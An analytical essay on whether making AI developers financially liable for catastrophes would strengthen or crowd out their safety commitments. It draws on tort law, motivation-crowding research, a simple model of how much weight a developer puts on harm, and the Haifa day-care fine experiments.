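# Would financial liability strengthen or weaken the safety commitments of AI developers?

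## The question and the terms it needs

Liability law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause to others. Economists generally expect the prospect of paying to make a company more careful. Research in psychology and economics on motivation crowding gives some reason to doubt this, because a payment or penalty can weaken people's existing reasons for behaving well. Some AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, say they exist partly to make advanced AI safe. Lawmakers and legal scholars propose to make developers pay for catastrophes their systems cause. No known study of AI developers directly tests whether the prospect of paying would strengthen or weaken their commitment to safety.

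Suppose that a developer has finished a new model. The developer has promised in a published policy to put safety before profit when the two conflict. This is a safety-mission commitment, which a company may also write into its charter or governance structure. In a few tests the model has given usable help with attacks on computer networks, and the safety team asks for eight more weeks to find out how often this happens. The delay would cost about $200 million in sales. If no court could ever make the company pay for a catastrophe, the executives would weigh the $200 million against the policy, their consciences and the company's reputation. Would the safety team be more likely to get its eight weeks if a statute made the company pay for whatever damage the model does?

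Liability gives developers a financial reason to test their systems, and it may also strengthen the moral reason, because a law that holds developers responsible shows everyone in the company that the public considers careless releases wrong. Lawyers call this the expressive effect of a law, as distinct from the effect of its penalties.

The rival hypothesis is that liability turns the norm into a cost to weigh. The company's lawyers estimate that eight weeks of testing would save $150 million in expected damages, the finance department calculates that the delay would cost $200 million, and the company releases the model on schedule. The executives would once have asked whether the release was right, but now they ask whether it is profitable. Their decision frame, meaning the kind of choice they think they are making, has changed from ethics to business. Nobody has acted dishonestly, but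 the same executives might have accepted the delay when they had no price to compare it with.

Liability may also leave the commitment unchanged. Executives who never took the policy seriously have no commitment to lose, and those who take it very seriously may keep doing so whatever the law is. Liability would then affect their behavior only through its financial cost, as economics textbooks assume.

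*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already obliges developers to take reasonable care. A new statute would raise the existing price of causing harm or make it more certain. If crowding occurs mainly when a price is first introduced, some of it may have happened already, and the contrast between the two imagined meetings overstates what a statute would change.

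### What a developer would have to pay

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to look to safety statutes, expert opinion and industry custom. If other developers routinely run the eight weeks of tests, skipping them is strong evidence of negligence. If the company ran them and took every other reasonable precaution, it owes nothing, even if a catastrophe follows. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. They could conceivably add the development of the most capable AI systems, though they are slow to extend the list.

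Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. A company that cannot pay the damages it owes out of its assets and insurance is judgment-proof. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes a hypothetical system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $2 billion. To extend his example, suppose the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected payment is then 0.2 percent of $50 billion, or $100 million. The developer's internalised share is the fraction of the expected harm that it expects to pay, here 5 percent. The victims bear the other 95 percent, and the developer has little reason to consider it except concern for them.

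A liability cap, a legal ceiling on damages, can shrink the share further. A cap of $10 billion would bring the share in the example down to 1 percent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what US nuclear power producers could owe and required them to insure up to that limit. Compulsory insurance without a low cap raises the share, because the insurer's money adds to the company's. The company also pays part of the cost immediately, as a premium, whereas a lawsuit might be years away. Weil wants insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident, because insurers typically insist on a cap of their own and might find risks of such uncertain size impossible to cover.

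Weil would put liability at the centre of AI governance. He proposes punitive damages after near misses to account for harm too great for any company to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use liability mainly to supplement regulation. They all discuss how well the law can make developers face the cost of the risks they create, but none of them considers whether attention to that cost might displace some other reason to be careful.

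### How the idea of crowding arose

Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do something for its own sake or because it is right, rather than for a reward or to avoid a penalty. Crowding out occurs when an outside incentive, such as a payment, a fine or an award of damages, reduces intrinsic motivation, and crowding in occurs when such an incentive increases it.

The idea entered social policy through a study of blood donation, *The Gift Relationship* (1970), by the British scholar Richard Titmuss. He compared Britain, where blood services did not pay donors, with the United States, where by 1967 he counted only 9 percent of donors as truly voluntary. *Altruism and Commerce* (Singer, 1973) reports that donations in England and Wales rose by 277 percent between 1948 and 1968, while voluntary community donations in New York fell from 20 percent of the supply in 1956 to 1 percent in 1966. The economist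 Kenneth Arrow objected that a market only adds an option, since anyone who wishes to give blood still can. Singer answers that people can still give, but their attitude to giving changes. One donor, a machine operator, had told Titmuss that people must come forward because you cannot get blood from supermarkets. That reason no longer holds once patients can buy blood. Singer admits that the evidence is inconclusive, which seems right, because Britain and America differed in much more than how they obtained blood.

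Psychologists came to a similar idea separately. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971. Deci gave 24 people interesting spatial puzzles over three sessions. In the second session he paid half of them $1 for each puzzle they solved, and in the third he told them that the money had run out. Midway through the first and third sessions he left the room, and someone secretly timed how long each person kept working on the puzzles when free to read magazines instead. From the first session to the third, those who had been paid cut their puzzle time by more than those who had not. In a second experiment, Deci paid a team of four headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team's speed barely improved, while an unpaid team continued to get faster. In a third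 experiment, praise did not have this negative effect.

These are small studies. The puzzle result was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues concede that a leading journal would very likely refuse the paper today. The paper was influential because of its method and its explanation. Deci held that a reward has a controlling aspect, which lowers intrinsic motivation by making people feel that something outside them is driving their behaviour, and an informational aspect, which raises it by showing them that they are doing well. Later experimenters found the same effect with other tasks and age groups. In 1996 Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron pooled the experiments and called the harm from rewards largely a myth. Deci, Richard Ryan and Richard Koestner replied in 1999 with a larger analysis of more than a hundred studies, in which expected, tangible rewards for doing a task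 reduced people's later interest in it. Deci and Ryan were defending their own theory, but they also identified specific errors in the earlier analysis, including misclassified studies.

The Zurich economist Bruno Frey brought the idea into economics in the 1990s and broadened it. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, apply it to every external intervention, including regulations with penalties, and allow that an intervention may weaken motivation (crowd it out), strengthen it (crowd it in) or leave it unchanged. They expect crowding out when people feel that the intervention controls them and crowding in when they feel that it supports them. Members of a safety team might take a liability statute as a sign that legislators do not trust them, or as backing in their arguments with the sales department.

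A developer's safety mission is more like caring about strangers than enjoying a puzzle. Frey and Jegen extend intrinsic motivation to such concerns by including civic virtue and the willingness to pay taxes. A 2008 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, which Ryan and colleagues describe, offers some experimental support. Toddlers of about 20 months helped nearly 90 percent of the time when an adult had dropped something or could not reach it. Those who received a toy for helping were later less likely to help than those who received praise or no response. So rewards can weaken the motivation to help, at least in very small children, but executives who face damages are in a very different situation.

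### Whether motives change and whether behaviour gets safer

Crowding out is a change in motives, whereas the net effect of an incentive is the change in behaviour once its direct effect and any crowding are added together. An incentive can therefore crowd out conscience and still make behaviour safer. Suppose conscience alone would get the safety team five weeks of testing. Under liability, conscience accounts for only two weeks, but fear of damages adds six, so the team gets eight. If the company is nearly judgment-proof, fear of damages may add only one week, and the total drops to three. The numbers are invented, and motives probably do not add up so neatly, but the example shows why someone could accept every finding about crowding out and still favour liability.

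Titmuss's readers have often conflated the two claims. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, note that he never predicted that payment would reduce the quantity of blood. He was concerned about its quality, its cost and the moral worth of the gift. Their review found seven randomised studies, with 93,328 participants, and could pool five of them. Incentives worth $3 to $15 had no statistically significant effect on the odds of donating. The estimate was a 22 percent rise in the odds, with a range from a 9 percent fall to a 63 percent rise. The trials are therefore compatible with a useful increase and give no sign of a large drop. Field evidence is more favourable to payment. *Rewarding Altruism* reports an experiment with nearly 100,000 people in which rewards raised donations, and larger rewards raised them more. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea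 After All?* quotes a review by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim in which 18 of 19 kinds of reward increased donations. None of this refutes Titmuss on attitudes, since donors may give more blood and still think of it differently.

A weak net effect is just as hard to interpret. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* reports a meta-analysis of economics experiments by Cala and colleagues (2022). After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish positive results, they found that financial incentives had a negligible average effect on performance. That average could mean either that money and crowding had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out, or that neither had much effect.

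Timing adds to the confusion, because economists usually look for crowding out while the incentive is in force and psychologists look for it after the incentive has gone, as Niza and colleagues observe. A liability statute would normally stay in force, so the economists' measure fits this question better. But even under a permanent statute, a developer expects to pay nothing for damage beyond its assets, or for harms such as election interference that, in Weil's view, tort law cannot handle. In those areas the developer is somewhat like Deci's subjects in the third session, who were offered no payment and had only their own interest to motivate them. If liability had weakened the developer's concern for safety in general, the loss would appear in those areas first.

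### Where a company's motive could sit

Deci studied individuals. A company has no feelings that an incentive could crowd out, so a developer's "intrinsic motivation" is shorthand for something about its people or its rules.

It may mean the motives of the founders, executives and directors who decide whether the safety team gets its eight weeks. Crowding theory applies most directly to them, since they are individuals making a choice, though they also answer to investors and may have large sums at stake. It may instead mean the motives and norms of the staff. An engineer who reports a worrying test result that nobody asked for acts on her own motives and on what her colleagues expect of one another. Liability could change those expectations without changing anyone's conscience, for instance if managers began to send every safety question to the lawyers.

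Liability cannot directly weaken a charter or governance structure in the way it might weaken a person's motivation. A rule that lets a board stop a release, for example, binds even directors who care little about safety. But liability can still affect how people interpret the rule, whether they amend it and whether they use it. A firm rule could therefore protect a commitment from crowding for some time, provided someone is still willing to invoke it.

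Evidence on motives inside companies is thin. Frey and Jegen describe a study by Harry Barkema of 116 managers in medium-sized Dutch firms in 1985, which compared the managers' working hours with how regularly and formally their superiors evaluated them. Managers worked longer hours under closer control by a parent company, but shorter hours under closer control by their own firm's chief executive. Control by a board of directors had no clear relation to hours. Frey and Jegen conclude that control harms motivation most when it comes from someone the manager knows. A court is about as impersonal as an overseer can be, so on this reading damages would crowd out little motivation. But hours of work are a poor measure of concern for third parties, and an evaluation is much milder than a ruinous judgment. Frey and Jegen also say that little crowding out among competing firms would be unsurprising,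 because successful firms learn to use rewards in a supportive way. AI developers compete hard, which somewhat supports the hypothesis that liability would leave their motives intact.

All of this assumes that the motive exists, which a published commitment does not prove. A safety mission can attract researchers who would not work for a company without it, reassure customers and improve the company's standing with officials. It may also let the company pay lower wages. Frey and Jegen cite evidence that government employees in many countries accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere. They suggest that these employees do so because they believe in the work, but allow that fringe benefits or an easier workload might also explain it. If a safety mission has the same effect on recruits, even a company with no concern for safety would have reason to announce one.

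This makes the developers' own conduct hard to interpret. If a company drops a safety commitment after a liability law passes, its leaders may have come to see safety as a matter of cost. Or the promise may have lost its commercial value because customers now rely on the law. Deci avoided the equivalent problem by watching people who thought they were alone and had nothing to gain. For a developer, the closest equivalent would be a costly delay that no law required and that the company never announced, but outsiders seldom learn of such delays.

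## How a price on harm could weaken or strengthen a safety norm

Researchers disagree about why payments and penalties sometimes weaken people's own motives. Atiq (2014), in *Why Motives Matter*, counts at least three competing explanations and does not choose between them. Each explanation predicts this effect only under certain conditions, so where those conditions don't hold, liability may leave a developer's motives unchanged or even strengthen them.

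### Control and feedback

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory on Deci's distinction between the controlling and informational aspects of a reward. In Atiq's summary, people who act for a reward or to avoid a punishment come to feel that someone else is directing them, especially if they can identify who. Over time they stop seeing the activity as something they might choose for themselves.

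Suppose an engineer designed the eight weeks of tests because she wanted to know what the model could do. After a liability statute passes, the company's lawyers might replace her plan with a checklist meant to look good in court. She may run every test on it, but she has less reason to look for unlisted dangers. If the lawyers instead ask her what a careful company would do and defend her answer to the sales department, the statute has given her more control over her work.

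Negligence law might strengthen a safety norm, because courts ask whether a company took reasonable care and do not usually prescribe particular tests. Atiq argues that open-ended legal standards like this can damage motives less than precise rules do, since people have to use their own judgement to comply. Liability is less likely to provide encouraging feedback. A court hears a case only after something has gone wrong, so a developer that prevents every accident never gets a favourable verdict. Insurers might provide that feedback by inspecting developers and lowering premiums for good practice. The theory also fits the engineer better than the executives, who have less autonomy to lose because they already answer to investors, customers and officials.

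### From an ethical question to a business one

A price may weaken a motive without anyone feeling controlled. Atiq describes another explanation, in which people focus on a reward or penalty and overlook the reasons they had before. The decision frame changed this way in the imagined meeting where executives compared expected damages with lost sales.

A Swiss survey, which Atiq also describes, suggests the effect can be large. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their own community, and half agreed. Among those offered between $2,175 and $6,525 in compensation, only a quarter agreed. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Only 6 percent said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk, which is some evidence that the offer did not put people off by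 making the site seem dangerous. It is not conclusive, because people do not always know why they change their minds. The Swiss were also being offered money to accept a risk to themselves, whereas a developer under liability law pays for putting other people at risk.

Liability could also strengthen a safety norm, because to estimate its expected damages a company has to ask how many people its model could hurt and how badly. A general discussion of ethics may never get that far. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) suggest in *Laws and Norms* that liability makes harmful acts more salient by marking them as acts that entitle the victim to compensation. But executives will see the victims' full losses only if the company's estimate covers the whole harm. If it covers only what a court could collect, a catastrophe twenty times larger than the company's assets looks the same as one that would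 just bankrupt it.

It also matters whether the sanction resembles a price or a punishment. Some scholars whom Atiq cites expect punishments to crowd out norms less than prices do. Ordinary damages resemble a price, since the company pays for the loss and may then carry on as before. When some day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness, more parents came late, perhaps because they saw the fine as a price. A finding of negligence or an award of punitive damages expresses condemnation, so it is harder to mistake for a price.

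### What people infer from a penalty

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, derive crowding out without assuming that people dislike incentives or get distracted by them. In their model everyone is rational, but one person knows more than the other. Suppose a manager knows how unpleasant a job is and the worker has only a rough idea. The worker takes the job if

θ(V + b) ≥ E(c)

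where θ (theta) is the probability that he succeeds, V is what success is worth to him, b is the bonus the manager pays for success, and E(c) is his estimate of how costly the work will be to him. A bigger bonus raises the left side. But the manager has more reason to offer a big bonus when she knows the job is bad and fears that he will turn it down. The worker understands this, so a generous offer also raises E(c).

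The bonus still makes the worker more likely to work while it lasts, because the manager would offer a smaller one if it were just as effective. Once it ends, he still has a lower opinion of the job but no bonus to make up for it.

Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to punishment. A parent who threatens a teenager with a severe penalty for smoking reveals that they believe smoking is tempting. The threat may work at home, but it makes the teenager more likely to smoke where the parent cannot catch him, because there he faces no penalty and still thinks smoking must be enjoyable. A developer is in a similar position when the harm is more than it could ever pay for.

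In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an incentive crowds out motivation only if the person who sets it knows something the other does not, and is more inclined to offer it when the job is worse or the temptation stronger. Otherwise they expect crowding in. Legislators usually know much less than developers about what an AI model can do and how much money a company would make by skipping tests, so a developer would learn little from a statute about its own temptations. It might learn something about its rivals if legislators acted because they had found other companies releasing models carelessly.

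Legislators are better placed to know how seriously the public takes a harm. Similar reasoning applies here with the opposite result, though this goes beyond Bénabou and Tirole's own examples. If heavy damages show that lawmakers consider a careless release a grave wrong, an executive who was unsure may come to agree. Light damages could instead persuade the executive that the matter is minor.

Bénabou and Tirole also point out that people offer the strongest incentives where they expect the worst behaviour, so an observer who only compares incentives with outcomes may conclude that incentives backfire even when they work. If legislatures impose strict liability mainly on industries with poor safety records, a simple comparison between industries will make liability look harmful to safety.

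### Credit for good behaviour

People also behave well to look good to others and to themselves. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, argue that rewards and punishments create doubt about why someone did a good deed. Suppose the company delays its model for eight weeks and announces the delay. Without liability, customers and recruits can see that it gave up $200 million it could have kept. With liability, they may suspect that its lawyers insisted. If the company wanted the credit, that reason to delay is now weaker. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, this loss of credit can offset part of an incentive's effect or outweigh it. A wish for public credit is not an intrinsic motive in the sense used here, though a wish for self-respect comes close. Losing either one still affects how careful the company is.

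Deffains and Fluet's working paper *Legal Liability when Individuals Have Moral Concerns* (2009, published in a law and economics journal in 2013) applies this to accidents. People in its model differ in how much they care about harming others. Without liability, those who care less take fewer precautions and cause more accidents, so an accident makes the person responsible look callous. Fear of that stigma makes everyone more careful. If strict liability applies and every victim collects, callous and conscientious people face the same cost and take the same care, so an accident reveals nothing about character and the stigma disappears. If only some victims collect, some stigma remains, but it is likely to be weaker than without liability.

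Liability can also make reputations matter more. Deffains and Fluet note that victims who can win money have a reason to go public, so more harm may come to light. A negligence verdict also reveals more than an order to pay under strict liability, because it concerns how the company behaved. Their later paper, *Social Norms and Legal Design* (2015), compares the two kinds of rule and finds that fault-based rules tend to make better use of people's concern for their image.

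How much the image motive matters to an AI developer depends on what outsiders can see. A delay that the company never announces earns credit only with its own staff. Bénabou and Tirole also distinguish between wanting honour and avoiding stigma. Long testing is a distinction when it is rare and admired, but becomes less of one as more companies adopt it, until nearly all do it and a company that skips it stands out. A statute that made long testing normal could therefore cost developers the credit for delaying but give them more reason to fear blame for not delaying.

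### Law as a statement of what is wrong

A law can have an expressive effect even when its penalties are small. Deffains and colleagues review experiments with public good games, in which each player gains by keeping their money but the group does better if everyone contributes. Some experiments add an obligation to contribute, backed by a sanction too weak to make contributing profitable. In a 2014 study, Galbiati and Vertova found that such an obligation raised contributions in two ways. Players expected others to give more, and many people give when they think others will. Players also gave more even when their expectations of others were the same, which suggests that the obligation had changed their own preferences.

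The effect on expectations could be especially important among competing developers. An executive who would like to delay a release may believe that a rival will release a similar model anyway, so that her delay would cost $200 million and protect nobody. If a statute makes her think the rival will delay too, she has a better reason to act on the concern she already had. The statute would not have this effect if courts could not reach her main rival, or if the rival had too little money for damages to deter it.

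A liability rule is less clear than a prohibition about whether causing harm is wrong. As Deffains and colleagues observe, it explicitly requires people to compensate for harm, perhaps only in some circumstances, but not to avoid causing it. One executive may conclude that causing harm is wrong, and another that it is permissible if one can pay.

Deffains and Fluet consider what happens under a negligence rule if people who meet the legal standard of care stop feeling guilty about the accidents they still cause. In their model, this does no harm and can make compliance more attractive, because they assume that courts set the standard at the right level. But van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to base the standard partly on industry custom. If that custom is lax, developers could feel no guilt as long as they do what everyone else does, and those who would have taken more care might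 no longer do so.

### Adding conscience to damages

None of these mechanisms shows by itself whether a developer would become more careful, because damages also give it a direct reason for care. Deffains and Fluet provide a way of adding the two together. A simplified version of their formula, leaving out reputation, needs two quantities:

- s is the internalised share, the fraction of the expected harm that the developer itself expects to pay for.
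- w is the social-concern weight, which measures how heavily the developer counts harm to others that it will not have to pay for. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (like its own loss).

Of each dollar of expected harm, the developer expects to pay s and counts that part in full, since it is the developer's own money. It does not expect to pay the remaining 1 − s, and counts that part at the rate w. So

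total weight on harm = s + w(1 − s)

With no liability, s is 0 and the total is w. If the developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes, s is 1 and the total is 1 whatever w is, so a company with no conscience is as careful as one with a strong conscience.

In place of s, Deffains and Fluet use the probability that a victim can prove the case and collect full damages, and they assume that everyone can afford to pay. Using s for a judgment-proof company adapts their model. The arithmetic is the same for a company that judges risks by their expected cost and counts each unpaid dollar of harm equally.

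The formula already includes one kind of crowding out. Liability reduces the contribution of conscience from w to w(1 − s), because Deffains and Fluet assume that people feel no guilt about harm they have compensated, even if a court forced them to. But the damages add s, so the total rises by s(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is below 1 and the developer expects to pay anything. Care therefore increases even though conscience contributes less. In their full model, a stricter law can reduce care only by weakening the stigma of causing harm. A small improvement in enforcement may reduce care, for example, if it lowers the stigma by more than it adds in damages.

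That result depends on w staying the same when the law changes. The mechanisms above are reasons why it might not. Let w₀ be the social-concern weight before the law and w₁ the weight afterwards. Liability makes the developer less careful if s + w₁(1 − s) is smaller than w₀, or, rearranging, if

w₁ < (w₀ − s) / (1 − s)

### When liability would make a developer less careful

Deffains and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.28 in a laboratory game where players could gain money at one another's expense and faced no liability. Nobody has measured the weight for an AI developer, and it could be much higher or lower. This section uses 0.28 only to show how the formula works.

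A company worth $1 trillion whose model caused a $20 trillion catastrophe could pay for at most one-twentieth of the harm, so s is at most 0.05, and less if some victims could not prove their case. Before the law, the total weight on harm is 0.28. With s at 0.05, if the law leaves w at 0.28, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.95, or 0.316. Liability would make the company less careful only if w fell below (0.28 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.242, a drop of about 14 percent.

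Suppose the eight weeks of testing would lower the probability of the catastrophe by 4 in 100,000, averting $800 million of expected harm, and would cost the company $200 million in sales. Without liability, the company values the tests at 0.28 × $800 million, or $224 million, and delays the release. With liability and an unchanged w, it values them at about $253 million and delays by a wider margin. But if liability reduces w to 0.20, the total weight falls to 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.24. The tests are then worth only $192 million to the company, and it releases the model on schedule. Liability has added $40 million to the value of testing through expected damages, but has reduced the contribution of conscience from $224 million to $152 million.

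The threshold changes quickly with the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for. The starting weight is 0.28 throughout the following table.

| Internalised share (s) | Liability reduces care if w falls below | Fall in w required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.273 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.242 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 64% |
| 0.28 | 0 | more than 100% (impossible) |

If damages cover more than 28% of the harm, they alone give the company more reason for care than its conscience did before, so liability cannot reduce care however far w falls. In general, liability can reduce care only if s is smaller than w₀. Crowding therefore matters most where damages cover little of the harm, as in the largest catastrophes, and hardly matters for accidents that a rich company can pay for in full.

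Under the same rule, a developer with a starting weight of 0.03 cares so little about outsiders that even an internalised share of 0.05 must make it more careful. Crowding out could make a developer less careful overall only if it cared substantially about outsiders to begin with. Critics who think that safety missions are mostly marketing should therefore worry less about crowding out than people who take the missions at face value.

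The 5 percent figure is too high for some precautions. The tests in the example make a catastrophe less likely, but suppose an emergency shutdown system would only halve the damage, from $20 trillion to $10 trillion. The company would go bankrupt and pay $1 trillion either way, so liability gives it no reason to install the system. Its share is effectively zero for that decision, and any fall in w reduces care.

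### Whether a remote penalty would change motives

A small internalised share makes crowding out more dangerous, but may also make it less likely. The executives in the example would face a ruinous judgment only in an event that none of them expects, so they might give it little thought. In that case the law would not change their decision frame, nobody would feel controlled, and w would stay at 0.28. The prospect of damages would still increase care slightly.

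The experiment behind the 0.28 figure does not settle the question. Players who became liable had to pay either with certainty or with a probability of one half, so none faced an unlikely penalty. The weight also rose when the experimenters introduced liability, so the fall to 0.20 in the example is hypothetical.

Even a remote penalty could affect motives. Liability affects a company long before any catastrophe, through insurance premiums, legal reviews and advice about what to put in writing. These routines could change how people think about safety even if the expected damages are small. An executive who never thinks about the $1 trillion judgment might still get used to hearing about safety from the legal department.

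Lawsuits over lesser harms might have the same result. The formula uses a single w for all harm, and a company's concern for outsiders may be fairly general. *Money That Costs Too Much* (Underhill, 2019) lists, as a possible effect of crowding out, a change in unpaid behaviour that depends on similar motives. A developer that regularly defends claims over small accidents, and pays for them in full, might come to regard safety as a legal expense and take that attitude into decisions about catastrophes. Damages would still make it careful about small accidents, where s is close to 1, but the fall in w would make it less careful about catastrophes, where s is close to 0.

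All this is conjecture. Underhill says that legal scholars' worries about crowding out are mostly speculative, because few field studies have examined particular laws. The formula shows how far w would have to fall to reverse the effect of liability, but predicting whether it would fall that far requires evidence from experiments and the record of other industries.

### Whether motives matter in themselves

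So far a fall in w has counted as bad only if it makes the developer less careful. Atiq thinks that losing a good motive is often regrettable even when behaviour stays the same or improves. He argues that most people would not want to live without kindness or a sense of duty, and that they value these motives for more than their results. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that if something is good, such as other people's welfare, wanting it for its own sake is good too. Some relationships also depend on motives. If a friend starts to see you only for your money, the friendship is over even if he visits as often as before. And because incentives change motives gradually, people may not notice a change they would have rejected if asked.

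Atiq's discussion of patents comes closest to the situation of safety researchers. American courts do not allow patents on laws of nature. Atiq suggests this is partly justified because it protects scientists' love of knowledge, and he thinks this reason holds even if money would produce more discoveries. A researcher who joined an AI company to prevent disasters and now spends her time protecting it from lawsuits has lost something similar to that love, even if she runs the same tests.

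One reply is that people harmed by an AI system care whether the harm happens, not why somebody tried to prevent it. Atiq accepts much of this. He says one can regret how incentives affect motives and still favour incentives for the good they do. For catastrophes, that good could be very large, since even the small reduction in risk in the example was worth $800 million. His point about friendship also applies less well to AI companies, because the public deals with them at arm's length and does not expect affection from them.

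Underhill adds that crowding out can have benefits, including more predictable behaviour. Outsiders cannot inspect an executive's conscience, and her successor may not share it, but the successor will face the same damages. However, this reassures potential victims only about harm that the company can pay for. If damages cover 5 percent of the harm from a catastrophe, the developer needs other reasons to prevent the remaining 95 percent, and liability may have crowded those reasons out.

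## Experiments on fines and small sanctions

The best-known evidence that a penalty can make people behave worse comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents came late to collect their children before, during and after a small fine, and found that more parents came late once the fine was introduced. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, who report that the paper has been cited more than 2,000 times, tried to reproduce this result in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* and failed.

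### The day-care fine

The ten private centres closed at 4 p.m. Parents had signed a contract that stated the closing time but no penalty for lateness, and when someone was late a teacher waited with the child. For four weeks in early 1998 the researchers only counted late collections. Then six randomly chosen centres announced on their notice boards that parents who came more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70. The other four centres introduced no fine. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without saying why.

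Gneezy and Rustichini published the count for every centre and week, which gives these averages:

| Late collections per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups rose in all six centres that had the fine, more than doubling on average, and did not fall when the fine ended. But with about 34 children per centre and five pickups per child each week, late pickups rose only from roughly 5 percent of the total to 11 percent, so most parents stayed punctual throughout.

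The 10-shekel fine was less than 1 percent of the monthly fee and much less than the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. But a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after half past four, so the fine was about the price of half an hour of babysitting. A parent who paid it could feel that she had paid for the extra care, even though the money went to the owner and the teacher who stayed late got none of it.

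Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One concerns information. Because the contract did not cover lateness, parents did not know what the manager would do if they were late too often, and she might even have expelled their child. Once she announced a fine, they had reason to think that a fine was the worst she would do. Parents tested this by coming late more and more often, which fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks. The explanation also fits the lateness after the fine ended, because ending it gave parents no reason to think the manager had become stricter. It does not require parents to have a conscience, so it is not crowding out in the sense used here.

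The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Before the fine, a teacher who waited with a child seemed to be doing the family a kindness, and decent people do not take advantage of kindness. The fine made her time look like a service for sale, which parents could buy whenever it suited them. This explanation, a form of crowding out, does not easily explain why the old restraint did not return in the last four weeks, after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that people who have once bought something go on treating it as merchandise, and they admit that they need three norms to explain three facts.

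"A Fine Is a Price" also mentions that lateness by some parents may encourage lateness by others. If a teacher is already waiting with one child, a second late parent barely inconveniences her, so once several parents are late, the others have less reason to hurry.

The two explanations have different implications for AI developers. At present, a company that caused a catastrophe could not be sure whether legislators would ban its products or take it over, or whether prosecutors would charge its executives. If the information explanation is right, a statute is dangerous when it makes the consequences look limited, as a low liability cap might but uncapped liability would not. If the norm explanation is right, any statute that makes harm look like something a company can pay for is a risk, even without a cap. But making a teacher wait for twenty minutes is a very minor wrong. It is hard to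 imagine executives coming to regard thousands of deaths as something they have paid for, although they might come to regard a skipped test that way.

The Haifa result was probably not a fluke. *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, an unpublished note by Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), reports a follow-up in ten centres, six of which introduced the same 10-shekel fine. Lateness again rose in those six, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. At the economist Ariel Rubinstein's suggestion, the managers agreed that he could telephone them to ask about the study.

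The researchers now had records for each family, and the families that were late most often before the fine had the largest increase in lateness after it. This fits somewhat poorly with the norm explanation, because scrupulous parents had the most restraint to lose and so should have changed most. Perhaps the families who most needed extra time paid for more of it, while scrupulous parents who could easily come on time had no reason to.

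### Attempts to reproduce the result

Metcalf and colleagues turned the Haifa situation into a hypothetical case and asked people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, what they would do. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms. The fines reduced the lateness that people predicted for themselves and others, and when the fine ended, their predictions returned to where they had started. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, showed the same pattern. Respondents showed very little sign of caring less about social reasons once there was a fine. They did respond to the measure based on social norms, so the survey could detect such motives.

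A survey of this kind cannot overturn a field experiment. The respondents were not actually running late to collect a child. They had to predict their own behaviour, and their answers may reflect only what most people assume, that fines deter. The parents in Haifa also took weeks to learn that nothing worse than a fine would happen, whereas the respondents answered as soon as they had read about the fine. The survey is still evidence against the simpler idea that people start to see an obligation as a purchase as soon as it has a price. If that change were quick and common, some of the answers should have shown it.

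In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants accepted a contract to do a real task and received real money for it immediately. If they failed to do the work, they kept the pay, but a partner had to do more. One group faced no penalty for failing, another faced a fine that was low compared with the extra work they caused, and a third faced a fine in proportion to that work. Average performance was the same in all three groups.

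Kornhauser and colleagues then divided the participants by how much they cared about other people's interests. The fines made the more generous participants perform worse and the more selfish ones perform better, and the two changes cancelled out. When the fine went to the experimenter, so that nobody could mistake it for compensation, the generous participants performed better.

If developers are like this, a liability law could make people who joined a company for its safety mission less careful and people who joined for the money more careful. This fits the formula for the total weight on harm. The law might still make the public safer if the second group, who were less careful to begin with, are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

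Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, found similarly mixed results in an online game. One player could take money from another, sometimes for free and sometimes at a cost that was the same whatever the amount taken. When Teixeira presented the cost as a fine, due after the taking, players took money less often but took more each time, and the total taken did not change significantly. Presenting it as a fee, due beforehand, reduced the total because more players stopped taking anything.

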